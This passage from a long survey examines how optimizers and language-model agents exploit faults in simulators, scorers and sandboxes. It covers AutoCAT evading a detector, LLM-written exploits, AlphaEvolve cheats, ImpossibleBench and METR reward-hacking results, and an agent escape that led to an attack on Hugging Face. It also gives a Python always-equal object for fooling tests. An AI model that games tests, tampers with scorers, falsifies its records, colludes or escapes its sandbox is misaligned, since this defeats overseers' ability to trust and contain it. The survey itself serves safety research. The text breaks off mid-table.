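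Luo and colleagues estimate that, for a cache set that holds eight blocks, about one random sequence in 20.5 million is a standard prime+probe attack. At 18 steps per sequence, blind search would need about 369 million steps, whereas the agent needed about one million. This comparison probably overstates the gap, because the estimate counts only prime+probe attacks, and finding any other type would also have ended the blind search. But the steps blind search needs grow exponentially with the size of the set, so learning would still have a large advantage on bigger caches.

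Because each step carried a small penalty, the agent learned attacks shorter than the textbook ones. With four possible secrets, the textbook attack checks four places in the cache. The agent learned to check three, since if none of them has changed, the secret must be the fourth. In other set-ups, it shortened the attack by using a different source of information from the textbook attack.

The results against defences are the most relevant to gatekeepers. Luo and colleagues trained a machine-learning detector on the textbook attack and on ordinary programs, and it classified 98.8% of test examples correctly. They then trained attacking agents with and without a penalty for being detected.

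| Attack | Correct guesses | Guesses per step | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 100% | 0.163 | 99.7% |
| Agent trained without the detector | 99.8% | 0.228 | 71.5% |
| Agent trained with a penalty for detection | 99.8% | 0.168 | 0.3% |

The agent lost about a quarter of its speed by evading the detector, but it remained slightly faster than the textbook attack. An operator who had looked only at the 98.8% would have had no warning of this. The same effect occurs in the French-speaker example.

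Another defence locks the victim's data in the cache so that the attacker cannot push it out. Earlier researchers had concluded, from a formal analysis of a simplified model, that it was secure as long as the attacker's and victim's programs shared no addresses. In about an hour of training, the agent found a leak through the cache's record of which data programs had used most recently, which the model did not include. Other researchers had already published this attack. The agent also found a new sequence against a third kind of defence, which looks for an unusual number of cache misses by the victim. Luo and colleagues worked out a general version by hand, and on four Intel processors it sent data up to 71% faster than the attack they compared it with.

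AutoCAT shows that a generator guided only by a score can both find unintended behaviour and use it. The reward prompted this use, because the generator earned points only for learning a secret that the system was meant to hide.

### Language models as exploit writers

Early results with language models were poor. In *Good News for Script Kiddies?*, Jin, Fu and Li (2025) gave five models, the strongest of them GPT-4o, five teaching exercises in software security. They also made versions with renamed variables and functions, in case the models had seen the originals in training. Another language model reviewed each attempt and suggested improvements, for up to 15 rounds. No model produced a working exploit for any of the renamed programs. GPT-4o usually made only one or two mistakes per attempt, such as miscalculating the length of some padding, but even one mistake generally stops an exploit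 from working. The models got no feedback from running their exploits, and the study did not test the reasoning models that appeared while it was under way.

In January 2026 Heelan reported a very different result with newer models that could test their own work. He built agents on Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 and asked them to write exploits for a previously unknown vulnerability in QuickJS, a small JavaScript interpreter. Another of his agents, also based on Opus 4.5, had found the vulnerability, so neither model could have read about it or seen an exploit for it.

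He set up six scenarios. Some added modern defences to the interpreter, and some added constraints, such as an unknown starting state for the heap or a ban on fixed memory offsets in the exploit. Depending on the scenario, the goal was to start a command shell, write a file or connect to an outside server. Each agent had ten runs of up to 30 million tokens (words or fragments of words) each. With Opus 4.5, a run that used all 30 million tokens cost about $30.

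The agents wrote more than 40 distinct exploits. GPT-5.2 solved all six scenarios and Opus 4.5 solved four. Most challenges took them less than an hour. Both began by turning the flaw into a small set of dependable operations for reading and changing the interpreter's memory. They worked out how to do this by reading the source code, running a debugger, and using trial and error. Bratus and colleagues had described human exploit writers working the same way. Heelan's post gives the number of exploits but not the share of runs that succeeded, so it doesn't show how reliable either model was.

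The hardest scenario combined most of the defences in common use. QuickJS ran with randomised memory addresses, data that it could not execute as code, limits on where it could jump, and a hardware-protected copy of its return addresses. A sandbox prevented it from starting a shell. Heelan had also removed every QuickJS function that gives access to files or the operating system, and the agent had to write a specified text to a specified file. GPT-5.2 solved it with a chain of seven function calls that Heelan had not seen described anywhere. The run took just over three hours and 50 million tokens, and cost about $50. Heelan puts the true cost closer to $150 because he had four agents working in parallel.

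Heelan gives two caveats. The first is that QuickJS has about a tenth of the code of the JavaScript interpreters in Chrome and Firefox and is at least ten times less complex. He expects models to manage the larger ones now or in the near future, but says nobody can be sure without using the tokens to try. The second is that the agents got past the defences through known flaws and gaps in how real systems deploy them, as human exploit writers usually do, and did not break any defence in a new and general way. Only the complete chains were new, necessarily so because the vulnerability was new.

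The first caveat is weaker for gatekeepers than for browsers, because an interpreter for a restricted format should be smaller than QuickJS, which implements a full programming language. However, Heelan supplied the agents with a memory error, so the experiment does not show what they would have done with an interpreter that had none. The second caveat would matter to an operator who relied on standard defences to contain a faulty interpreter, since the agents found ways to use known gaps in those defences. Both models are older than Claude Mythos Preview, so current models would probably do at least as well.

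The models alone cannot explain why Heelan's results differ from those of Jin and colleagues. Heelan's targets were harder, but his agents could run them as often as they liked and see what happened, and a long run gave the agents thousands of times more text to work with than a short exchange.

### Which problems allow offline search

Heelan concludes more broadly that organisations will soon be able to turn tokens into exploits without being limited by the number of skilled people they employ. As his scenarios got harder, he could keep finding solutions by spending more, until his budget ran out. He says OpenAI reported something similar for Aardvark, its vulnerability-finding project, where more tokens led to more and better bugs.

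To search for solutions without human help, an agent needs a place to work, suitable tools, a model good enough to learn from what it sees, and a quick and accurate way to check a solution. Exploit writing has an unusually good check, because an exploit lets a program do something it should be unable to do. In some of Heelan's scenarios, a test program waited for a network connection that JavaScript code in QuickJS has no normal way to make, and the exploit worked if the connection arrived.

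The search must also be possible offline, where mistakes waste only tokens. This is the case when writing an exploit for a program that one can copy and run. An attacker moving through a company's network after a break-in has to do part of the search in the real network, where a wrong step may alert the defenders and end the operation. Heelan thinks his experiments are weaker evidence about such tasks. He suggests judging progress on them by whether companies manage to automate the work of the people who keep large computer systems running, who also face actions they cannot undo, such as deleting a live database.

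A generator with tools and a copy of the interpreter behind its gatekeeper has everything Heelan's agents had except the instruction to attack. It could use a score computed by a program to check its attempts.

Heelan also criticises how laboratories and government institutes measure this ability. He argues that security competitions, artificial tasks and old vulnerabilities reveal little about whether a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in hard targets. He would like the laboratories and institutes to run their agents against the Linux kernel and Firefox, and to publish how many tokens they spent and how many exploits they produced. He writes that a result of zero exploits would be useful as long as the number of tokens was very large.

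## Evolutionary search and game-playing agents that exploited faults unasked

Heelan asked his agents for exploits, and AutoCAT earned points only by learning a secret. Other researchers asked their optimizers for things such as a swimming creature, a brake for a landing aircraft or a high score in an arcade game, and got exploits anyway. Most of them used *evolutionary search*, which scores a population of candidate designs, copies the best ones with small random changes, and repeats. Only the score, called the fitness function, guides the search.

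Stories of this kind mostly spread by word of mouth until Lehman, Clune and colleagues published 32 first-hand accounts of surprising results in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2020). The editors chose them from 90 submissions as a "greatest hits" collection.

Many of the 32 cases involve a badly chosen goal rather than an interpreter fault. In 1994 Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of blocks and scored them on their average ground speed over ten simulated seconds. They evolved into tall, rigid towers that scored well by falling over. A perfect simulator would have given the towers the same score, so Sims changed the scoring to let each creature settle before measurement began. In the cases below, a correct interpreter would not have given the high score.

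### Energy from nowhere

When Sims tried to evolve swimmers, some reached unrealistic speeds by twitching small body parts very fast. His simulator used Euler's method, which works out the forces at one moment, treats them as constant for a short step, moves everything accordingly, and starts again. The errors are small for slow movements but add up for fast ones.

A weight on a spring shows where the energy comes from. If the weight swings with angular frequency ω and the simulator takes steps of *h* seconds, Euler's method gives the new position as *x* + *hv* and the new velocity as *v* − *hω*²*x*. The energy is proportional to *v*² + *ω*²*x*² and should stay constant, but each step multiplies it by exactly 1 + *h*²*ω*². With steps of a hundredth of a second, a weight that takes about three seconds to swing back and forth gains 4% in a second, while one that swings about three times a second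 has 50 times its original energy after a second. Sims's creatures had driven joints instead of springs, so his figures would differ, but the error grows with speed in the same way. A slightly faster twitch scores slightly higher, so the search can reach the fault through small improvements.

Sims found another fault when he evolved creatures to jump. A creature that knocked the corners of two of its own body parts together in a certain way triggered an error in the collision code that threw it into the air. After he patched these faults, the creatures evolved many ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics.

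Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots built from small cells. To save computing time, their simulator used longer time steps for robots with fewer cells, on the assumption that these were more stable. The robots evolved to have only a few cells. During the long time steps, their lowest cells sank into the ground between collision checks, and the simulator then pushed the cells out with a force that real ground would not supply. If that force grows in proportion to depth, a time step ten times as long gives a cell a hundred times as much energy. The robots vibrated and drifted quickly across the floor.

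This case resembles the toy language, where a program could write to the cell that stored the interpreter's position. The search controlled the robot's size, which also determined how precisely the interpreter ran. Cheney's team raised the minimum size, increased the damping on contact with the ground, and changed how the simulator set its time steps.

William Punch worked with physicists who wanted low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms and had a well-vetted model of the forces between them. The search put all the atoms at the same point. The physicists patched the model, the next run broke another physical law, and they ended the collaboration. Lehman and colleagues classify this as a case of badly chosen goals, but the fault was in the interpreter, here the force model, because a correct model of carbon would have scored those arrangements very poorly. The physicists had presumably vetted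 their model only on arrangements a physicist would consider, and the search was not limited to those.

### Overflows, crashes and missing files

In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved software to control the cable that brings an aircraft to a stop when it lands on a carrier. The score rewarded low mechanical stress on the aircraft, hook, cable and pilot. Feldt expected the search to take many generations, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. He could find no bug in the evolutionary algorithm and began to suspect the simulator. The evolved controllers produced forces so large that their values overflowed and rolled over to zero, which the simulator treated as zero stress. The same kind of error in V8 turned 66,000 jumps into 464.

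That same year, students in an artificial intelligence class at the University of Texas at Austin wrote programs to play five-in-a-row on an infinitely large board. One entry was an evolved neural network whose output units could specify extremely distant squares. It won many games by opening with such a move. The opposing programs, which were the faulty interpreters in this case, enlarged their stored boards to include the square, ran out of memory, crashed and forfeited.

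GenProg, a system that repairs buggy programs by evolution, has run into several loopholes. One experiment scored each candidate by comparing its output with the correct output, stored in text files. After several generations, many candidates suddenly had perfect scores, but when the researchers read the programs, they found them still broken. One candidate had deleted the files, and with nothing to compare, the scoring script gave full marks to that candidate and all its peers. This is a real example of the editable results file described earlier. Selection had not favoured the deletion, since it gave the candidate no advantage over its rivals, but this one accident made every later score meaningless.

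Some faults were easy to see. In NERO, a video game in which robots evolve while people play, players build walls to teach the robots to go around obstacles. The robots repeatedly evolved a wiggle that exploited a little-known bug in the Torque game engine and let them climb straight up the walls.

### Two bugs in Q*bert

In 2018 Patryk Chrabaszcz and colleagues at the University of Freiburg used a simple evolutionary algorithm to train neural networks to play Atari games. Each network chose its actions from the screen image and was judged by its game score. In Q*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of platforms and must finish each level to reach the next.

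One agent used a known bug. It lured an enemy into jumping off the platforms with it and scored the points for the kill. Because the game did not count the agent's own death, the agent could repeat this until the run reached its limit of 100,000 frames.

Another agent found a previously unreported bug. If it completed the first level through a particular sequence of moves, the game did not go on to the second. The platforms blinked, and the agent collected a huge number of points while moving about with no apparent purpose. The counter only goes up to 99,999, so it rolled over many times. The agent scored nearly a million, while the best published score had been around 24,000. The game's original developers, who had worked on a different version, didn't know of the bug after decades of play.

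The agent had to do something fairly specific to trigger this bug, but it did not have to search far from ordinary play. Finishing the first level earns points anyway, so training would have pushed the agent to do that even without the bug. Once it triggered the bug, it kept scoring without any further skill. A bug in the fifth level would have been much harder for the same agent to reach.

### Ways around a restriction

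Ecarlat and colleagues used MAP-Elites, an algorithm that collects a varied set of controllers, to find ways for a robot arm to move a small box to as many places on a table as possible. They then disabled the gripper so that it could not open or close, and expected the arm to push the box around clumsily. But some controllers swept the arm across the table so that the box struck the gripper, forced its fingers apart and ended up firmly held.

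Grasping did not require a simulator bug. The researchers had removed the command for opening the gripper and assumed that this made grasping impossible, just as the designers of the toy language left out jumps and assumed that every program would run straight through. The algorithm rewarded variety, much as a fuzzer does, and did not specifically reward grasping.

Charles Ofria worked with Avida, a system in which small programs copy themselves and compete for computing time. Avida has no fitness function, but programs that copy themselves faster leave more descendants. Ofria wanted to keep copying speed constant, so he had the system pause at every mutation, run the mutant alone in a test environment, and delete it if it copied itself faster than its parent.

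Speeds stayed level for a while, then rose. Ofria discovered that the test always used the same inputs, and that the programs had evolved to recognise them and stop copying themselves. When he gave the test the same random inputs as the normal environment, the programs evolved to perform their speed-boosting tasks only some of the time. A program that performed a task half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test and could still gain speed afterwards. Ofria solved the problem by comparing programs with their ancestors in the live population and deleting any that would have been faster.

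Programs in Avida evaded the test without any motive to deceive. The test deleted every fast program that behaved normally under test, which left the fast ones that did not. AutoCAT's agent earned an explicit reward for evading its detector, but in Avida deletion alone produced a similar result. Ofria's working fix measured programs' speed where it had its effect. A gatekeeper cannot do this because it has to decide before an output takes effect.

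### What the specification leaves out

In Adrian Thompson's 1996 experiment, by contrast, the evolved design did what he asked. He used a reconfigurable chip, whose components can be wired together in many ways, and scored each wiring on how well it distinguished a fast electrical signal from a slow one. After 5,000 generations, one circuit did this perfectly.

The circuit depended on the temperature of the laboratory and on manufacturing quirks of that particular chip. When Thompson disabled components that had no connection to the main circuit, he expected no change, but performance got worse. The circuit apparently relied on some subtle electromagnetic coupling between parts that were unconnected on the wiring diagram. It would have failed on a chip that behaved exactly as an engineer's description says. Formally verified systems are also vulnerable to behaviour that the description leaves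 out, as Dalrymple and colleagues concede, but Thompson's search exploited such behaviour with no attacker involved.

Babak Hodjat was testing a system that evolves sets of logical rules when it produced a solution that seemed to have too few rules to work. He suspected a bug in the scoring, so he ran the solution on every possible case, and it passed them all. The solution relied partly on the order in which the engine evaluated the rules, an effect nobody had planned.

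Almost all these optimizers exploited a single fault, once or repeatedly, and did not combine several operations into a program. The closest case to programming a weird machine arose in Tierra, an artificial world that Tom Ray built in 1990, in which self-copying programs shared a computer's memory. A jump instruction in Tierra looks for a matching pattern of code, which can lie in another program. Some programs lost their own copying code and ran a neighbour's instead, which made them shorter and quicker to copy. Other programs evolved to escape these parasites, and some captured the parasites' processor time.

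Like BOPC, programs in Tierra ran somebody else's code for their own purposes, and they did so the first time the system ran without crashing. However, the pattern-matching worked as Ray had designed it, and he had built Tierra hoping for surprises, so it's hard to say that he meant to exclude this one.

### AlphaEvolve and the gaps between sample points

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve also runs an evolutionary search, but a language model writes the changes. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, tried it on 67 mathematical problems. Most involve finding an object, such as a set of points or a function, that maximizes or minimizes some quantity.

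For each problem, a person writes an evaluator, a program that runs a candidate program and returns a score. The language model receives some of the best candidates so far and writes altered versions, the evaluator scores them, and the better ones are used in the next round. In the mode the team used most, the candidate is itself a search procedure. It has a fixed time, say 100 seconds, to improve on the best object found so far, and its score is that of the best object it finds. A single call to the language model can therefore start a search through millions of objects. Thousands of calls may be enough for a problem, but the number of objects tried can be far larger, and that number determines the chance of meeting a rare fault.

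Georgiev and colleagues report a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system exploited loopholes in the set-up instead of solving the problem. One cause they name is an evaluator that checks only at sample points a condition that must hold everywhere.

Suppose the task is to find a function on the interval from 0 to 1 that is never negative and has the lowest possible average. The correct answer is the function that is zero everywhere. The evaluator cannot test infinitely many points, so it tests 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The function −1000 sin²(10π*x*) passes because it is zero at all eleven points, but it falls to −1,000 between them and its average is −500. A larger multiplier would lower the average further, without limit. Testing 1,001 evenly spaced points does not help, because −1000 sin²(1000π*x*) is zero at all of those.

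One remedy is to accept only functions made of ten flat steps of equal width, so that one test inside each step covers every point. The other is to use a proven limit on how steeply the function can fall, and to assume that it falls that steeply between test points.

The team met a fault of this sort on its first problem, where the evaluator estimated integrals numerically and AlphaEvolve could propose any function. AlphaEvolve always ended up with a highly irregular function that made the estimate inaccurate and produced an impossibly high score. The team writes that it would now allow only step functions with fixed step sizes, a format that had improved the known bounds on several related problems.

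Another case is the smallest share of triangles a network of points can have, given the share of all possible pairs that it links. A network can link half of all pairs without forming any triangles if it has two equal groups and links only points in different groups. With three equal groups linked in the same way, it links two thirds of all pairs, and two ninths of all triples form triangles. Between these two cases, the minimum follows a curve that the mathematician Alexander Razborov established.

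The team asked AlphaEvolve for 100 networks, plotted the two shares for each, joined the points with straight lines, and gave better scores to smaller areas under the lines. But the true curve bulges upwards between one half and two thirds, so a straight line between two real networks passes below any point a network can reach. Razborov's formula gives the size of the gap when the only two networks are the ones just described.

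| Share of pairs linked | Smallest possible share of triangles | Straight line | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 55% | 7.3% | 6.7% | 15.0% |
| 60% | 14.2% | 13.3% | 22.2% |
| 65% | 20.4% | 20.0% | 22.2% |
| 66.7% | 22.2% | 22.2% | 22.2% |

AlphaEvolve chose its networks so that the lines cut off as much of the bulge as possible. The networks were all genuine, but the evaluator made a false assumption about the space between them. To make the task harder, the team had asked only for 100 lists of numbers, without saying what the problem was. The language model therefore probably could not have distinguished a cheat from a solution, but the score was enough to lead it to the cheat.

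The corrected score uses the facts that removing links never creates triangles and that adding 1% of all possible links adds at most 3% of all possible triangles. Between two networks, the evaluator now assumes the highest value these facts allow, so the search can lower its score only by supplying more real networks. With this change, the search converged on the correct curve.

The team noticed the mistake because AlphaEvolve's area was smaller than the area under Razborov's curve, which is the smallest possible. An open problem has no known optimum to check against, so a mistaken score slightly better than the record can look like a real improvement. Surprising scores are sometimes right. On a problem about the roots of polynomials, AlphaEvolve's results contradicted what the team believed, and the team found an oversight in its own analysis. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math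 Has Arrived* (2026) describes a later project in which mathematicians asked AlphaEvolve to maximize one quantity, studied its program, and discovered a structure in a well-known object that they had not been looking for.

Elsewhere the team designed its evaluators to guard against such faults. In a search for cylinders that all touch each other, it required them to touch inside a fixed cube, because the search could otherwise have exploited rounding errors by using nearly parallel cylinders. For one problem, it tried both a fast evaluator with rounded arithmetic, which it calls "leaky", and a slower one with exact fractions. For another, it tested candidates at sample points during the search and checked the results on a finer set of points afterwards. A strict final check keeps false results out of the published paper, but it can't recover the search effort wasted on exploiting a fault.

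### How often it happens

These cases are the clearest evidence of unprompted use so far, since the optimizers exploited faults while their operators wanted something else. But they don't give a rate, because a run in which nothing odd happened produces no story. Ninety submissions could come from a field in which one project in five meets an exploitable fault, or one in five hundred. Lehman and colleagues conclude that the diversity and abundance of their stories suggest that surprise is common in digital evolution, but stories alone can't show this. They suggest a survey to measure how often researchers are surprised. They also think a badly chosen goal is probably the most common source of surprise, so exploited faults would be only part of the total.

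Other biases lead to underreporting. Researchers who find a simulator bug usually fix it, rerun the experiment and publish only the final version. Some exploits must also have gone unnoticed, particularly those that raised a score by a believable amount. Feldt became suspicious because his solutions were nearly perfect almost immediately, and the GenProg researchers became suspicious because many perfect scores appeared together.

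The AlphaEvolve project comes closer to a proper sample, because the team set out to report every problem it tried, including the failures. According to Quanta Magazine, AlphaEvolve improved on the best known result in 23 of the 67 problems, matched it in 36 and fell short in the other eight. But the team learned from its early mistakes and wrote later evaluators to avoid them, so the share of problems on which cheating occurred would depend as much on the team's care as on the system.

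The interpreters also matter because most were physics simulators, games and scoring scripts that people wrote to be fast or convenient, not to withstand hostile input. Some of their faults also gave partial credit, as with the twitching swimmers, whereas a gatekeeper that only accepts or rejects gives none.

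## Language-model agents that exploit their tests and environments

A language-model *agent* is a language model that works in a loop, running a command or editing a file, reading the result and choosing the next step. It can often read the software that scores it, whereas the evolved robots and game-playing networks could not and found its faults by trial and error. Its training data also included a great deal of writing about how software fails. Developers use reinforcement learning to train such agents on tasks that a program scores, and evaluators test them on similar tasks. In both settings, the agent may be able to raise its score through a fault in the scoring program.

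### How a scorer reads an agent's work

In a typical coding task, the agent receives a written description of what the code should do, a copy of the project, and tools for running commands. It works in a *sandbox*, an isolated virtual computer. When the agent submits its work, a scoring script loads the code, calls it on a few inputs, compares each result with an expected value, and records a pass or fail. Research tasks may ask for a faster program or a more accurate model, and the script then measures running time or accuracy.

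The interpreter here is everything that turns a submission into a score: the language runtime, the test framework, the code that compares outputs, the clock, and the files that hold the expected answers. A careful gatekeeper would keep the generator away from all of these. Some evaluations instead leave the tests in the sandbox, where the agent can read or even edit them, and some run the agent's code in the same process as the scorer.

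Suppose a test written in Python checks that a function returns 4 for the input 2, with the line `assert f(2) == 4`. To evaluate `==`, Python normally looks up an equality method that belongs to the value on the left. For an ordinary number, that method compares the two numbers. But Python lets programmers define new kinds of object with equality methods of their own, such as this one:

```
class AlwaysEqual:
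    def __eq__(self, other):
        return True
```

If the function returns such an object, the test passes. A test that expected 5 would pass too.

This is a clear case of unintended interpreter behaviour. The test's author wanted a pass only if the function returned 4, but the script records a pass even though the function returned no number. The pass would disappear on an interpreter that did what its author meant, for instance by reading the answer as a plain number. Python works as its manual describes, just as printf did in the classic format-string attack. The mistake is in the scoring script, which lets the submission supply the comparison code. If the script ran the submission in a separate process and accepted only a line of digits from it, the object could not pass the test.

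### Tasks that only a cheat can pass

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures how often agents do such things by giving them tasks with no honest solution. The tasks came from 349 in SWE-bench, which asks for repairs to real software projects, and 103 programming puzzles in LiveCodeBench. A language model altered the tests to contradict the written description. In the *one-off* version, one expected value is wrong. For example, a test requires 5 where the description implies 4. In the *conflicting* version, the tests require both 4 and 5. For SWE-bench, Zhong and colleagues ran each altered test on the project's real repair and on an empty one, and dropped the task if either passed.

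The agents could read and edit the tests and had several tries, with feedback after each failure. They were instructed to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was flawed. An agent that passed had therefore almost certainly cheated.

On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5 passed 54%, Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50% and o3 passed 49%. GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks but only 2.9% (three of 103) of the one-off LiveCodeBench puzzles. More capable models generally cheated more, although Anthropic's newer models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7.

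Modest changes to the set-up moved these rates a long way.

| Change | Model | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions (LiveCodeBench) | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter instructions (LiveCodeBench) | o3 | over 85% | 33% |
| Option to stop and call for a person (SWE-bench) | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| Option to stop and call for a person (SWE-bench) | o3 | 49% | 12% |
| Several submissions with feedback (SWE-bench) | Average of all models | 33% | 38% |

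The option to stop reduced cheating much less for Claude Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests nearly eliminated cheating but made the agents worse at the original, solvable tasks. Making the tests read-only restored performance on those tasks and stopped agents from editing the tests, but agents could still cheat in other ways.

Zhong and colleagues found that the easier a task was in its original form, the more often agents cheated on its impossible version. This need not contradict the selection argument that harder tasks raise the faulty share of accepted outputs, because no honest pass is possible on these tasks, so difficulty can only affect the chance of cheating successfully. They suggest that an agent may need to understand a large project before it can cheat in it, much as it would to repair it. In the two benchmarks where agents cheated more on harder tasks, the planted exploits stayed the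 same while the honest route became longer.

ImpossibleBench therefore does not estimate how often agents cheat in ordinary work. It shows what they do when a task cannot be completed honestly, and most people who set a task do not know whether it can be.

### Cheating where an honest solution exists

METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, found agents cheating on tasks that they could have solved honestly. In METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), an early version of o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks. Cheating was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, which implies a rate of about 30%. On one RE-Bench task, o3 cheated in every run. METR suggests that o3 may have cheated more on RE-Bench because it could see the whole scoring function, which made the function easier to bypass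 and may have given o3 the idea. The RE-Bench tasks were also harder, and the agent software was different.

In one run, METR asked o3 to write a fast GPU program. o3's program searched the scorer's memory for the correct answer, which the scorer had already computed, and returned it. It also disabled the synchronisation that the timing depended on, so it appeared to finish almost instantly. In another run, o3 returned an object that compared as equal to anything. In a third, it replaced the scoring function with one that always reported success.

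These rates are probably too low. METR looked for cheating in two ways, by inspecting unusually high scores and by having another model read the transcripts. On a set of runs by an older model, the two methods found five cases in total. Inspecting high scores found three and the monitoring model found four, but only two cases were found by both, so there were probably others that neither method caught. METR also had trouble deciding what to count. In many runs of one task, the agent wrote code to read answers that it wrongly assumed were in its sandbox, and METR counted these failed attempts as reward hacking.

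Although people who took METR's tests had a financial incentive to score well, METR knows of only one who cheated the way the models did. But people could cheat in simpler ways, such as starting the clock late, and a few did.

Government testers have since found the same behaviour. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. AISI tested three OpenAI models and two Anthropic models on cybersecurity tasks with explicit rules, and all five took shortcuts or forbidden actions. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives GPT-5.4's cheating rate as 14.1%. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also found agents using their tools to cheat, and built a program that searches its old transcripts for such cases.

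### A measurement that depends on how cheating counts

By June 2026, cheating was frequent enough to spoil a measurement. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled people, that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the estimate comes from more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a whole day. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same agent software. The estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated the runs that involved cheating.

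| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

Suppose, as a made-up example, that an agent makes ten runs at a task that takes a person 16 hours. It solves the task honestly in three runs, cheats in four and fails in three. If cheating counts as failure, its success rate is 30% and the task is beyond the model's horizon. If METR drops the four cheating runs, the rate is 50% and the task is exactly at the horizon. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 70% and the task is well within the horizon.

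METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. For several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, every run involved cheating, so excluding the cheating runs left no data. This fits the prediction that exploits dominate where honest success is rare, but METR did not test that prediction, and its definition of cheating also includes strategies that a task's rules forbid. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol's intermediate submissions included code that revealed a task's hidden tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

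OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, and METR says the review did not change its conclusions. METR relied on other benchmark results, shared by OpenAI, to judge that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, some OpenAI agents went beyond their sandboxes. OpenAI was testing several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. In each task, the agent must exploit a specified software vulnerability and retrieve a hidden string, called a *flag*, as proof. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks, because it wanted to measure the models' full ability. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access.

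On 8 July, an agent that could not solve its task began leaving messages on an internal server meant only for supplying software packages, and other agents found them. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI had launched had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents reached the internet through previously unknown flaws in the package server. They then used exposed passwords and further flaws, including one in how Hugging Face's servers read uploaded datasets, to run their own code on dozens of the company's machines.

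OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. A never-solved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other task. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to join the discussion.

The agents' apparent motive was the score. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), written by one of the three outside investigators, reports that within about four hours agents had found a general way to produce the flag for any task. But some had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. They spent the following days looking for ways to make a cheat look legitimate.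 They tried to swap the software they were supposed to attack for an easier target, tamper with the scorer, and falsify the records of their own actions. In their reasoning, agents most often said they joined the attack to learn how the scorer worked.

OpenAI emphasizes agents looking up solutions online more than METR does, and calls this a primary driver. OpenAI and METR agree that the agents were trying to get a passing score. METR based its account on about 1,300 transcripts that include the models' private reasoning, but there was so much material that its investigators delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

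OpenAI's scorer did not check how an agent had obtained its flag. Many agents already had the right answer before the attack began, so the attack gained them nothing.

Training probably encouraged the behaviour. In its technical report, OpenAI found that cheating and probing of the surrounding infrastructure increased during training runs that contributed to the research model. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library that it could test but not see. It exploited a flaw in the set-up, copied the library into its submission and received a high reward. When OpenAI later tested models on ExploitGym with the instructions and agent software that its customers get, attempts to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100, though it calls these experiments preliminary.

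This case falls between prompted and unprompted use. OpenAI had asked the agents to attack software, and the safeguards against doing so were off, but nobody had asked them to attack the package server, the scorer or Hugging Face.

### Attacks outside the task in simulation

AISI later studied a related tendency in simulations. On 28 September, it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did. These attacks corrupt a component that the real target relies on.

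OpenAI maintains that Astra is less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. This claim and AISI's can both be true, because OpenAI's tests and AISI's simulations cover different situations. A model that usually respects its limits might still break them often when a long cyber task goes badly. OpenAI acknowledges in a later note in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

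In one of AISI's cyber evaluations, agents also acted against real outside systems on the open internet. The software developer Simon Willison points out that AISI had deliberately given them internet access with the developers' cyber safeguards turned off, and he was not surprised by the result. Most of the actions came from Claude Mythos 5. In one case, an agent proposed a harmful change to a software project, and a second agent pretended to have reviewed it.

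These results are strong evidence that some models will exceed the bounds of a cyber task. They are weaker evidence that models exploit interpreters, since deceiving a project's maintainers exploits people rather than a parser.

### Tampering, flawed tests and interpreter faults

The cases in this section fall into three kinds. In *tampering*, the agent changes the scorer itself, as o3 did when it replaced the scoring function. With a *flawed test*, the scorer works as its author intended, but the check is so weak that a program can pass by recognising the test's inputs, or an agent can pass by copying the answer from a public website. In an *interpreter fault*, the agent leaves the scorer's code unchanged, but its submission puts the scorer into a state its author meant to exclude, as the always-equal object does.

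Tampering is also unintended behaviour, but it is much easier to prevent. A gatekeeper that the generator cannot write to already rules out the simplest forms of it.

Zhong and colleagues come closest to counting each kind. They had a language model sort the successful cheats on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks into four methods, which fit the three kinds as follows.

| Kind | Method | GPT-5 and o3 | Claude models and Qwen3-Coder |
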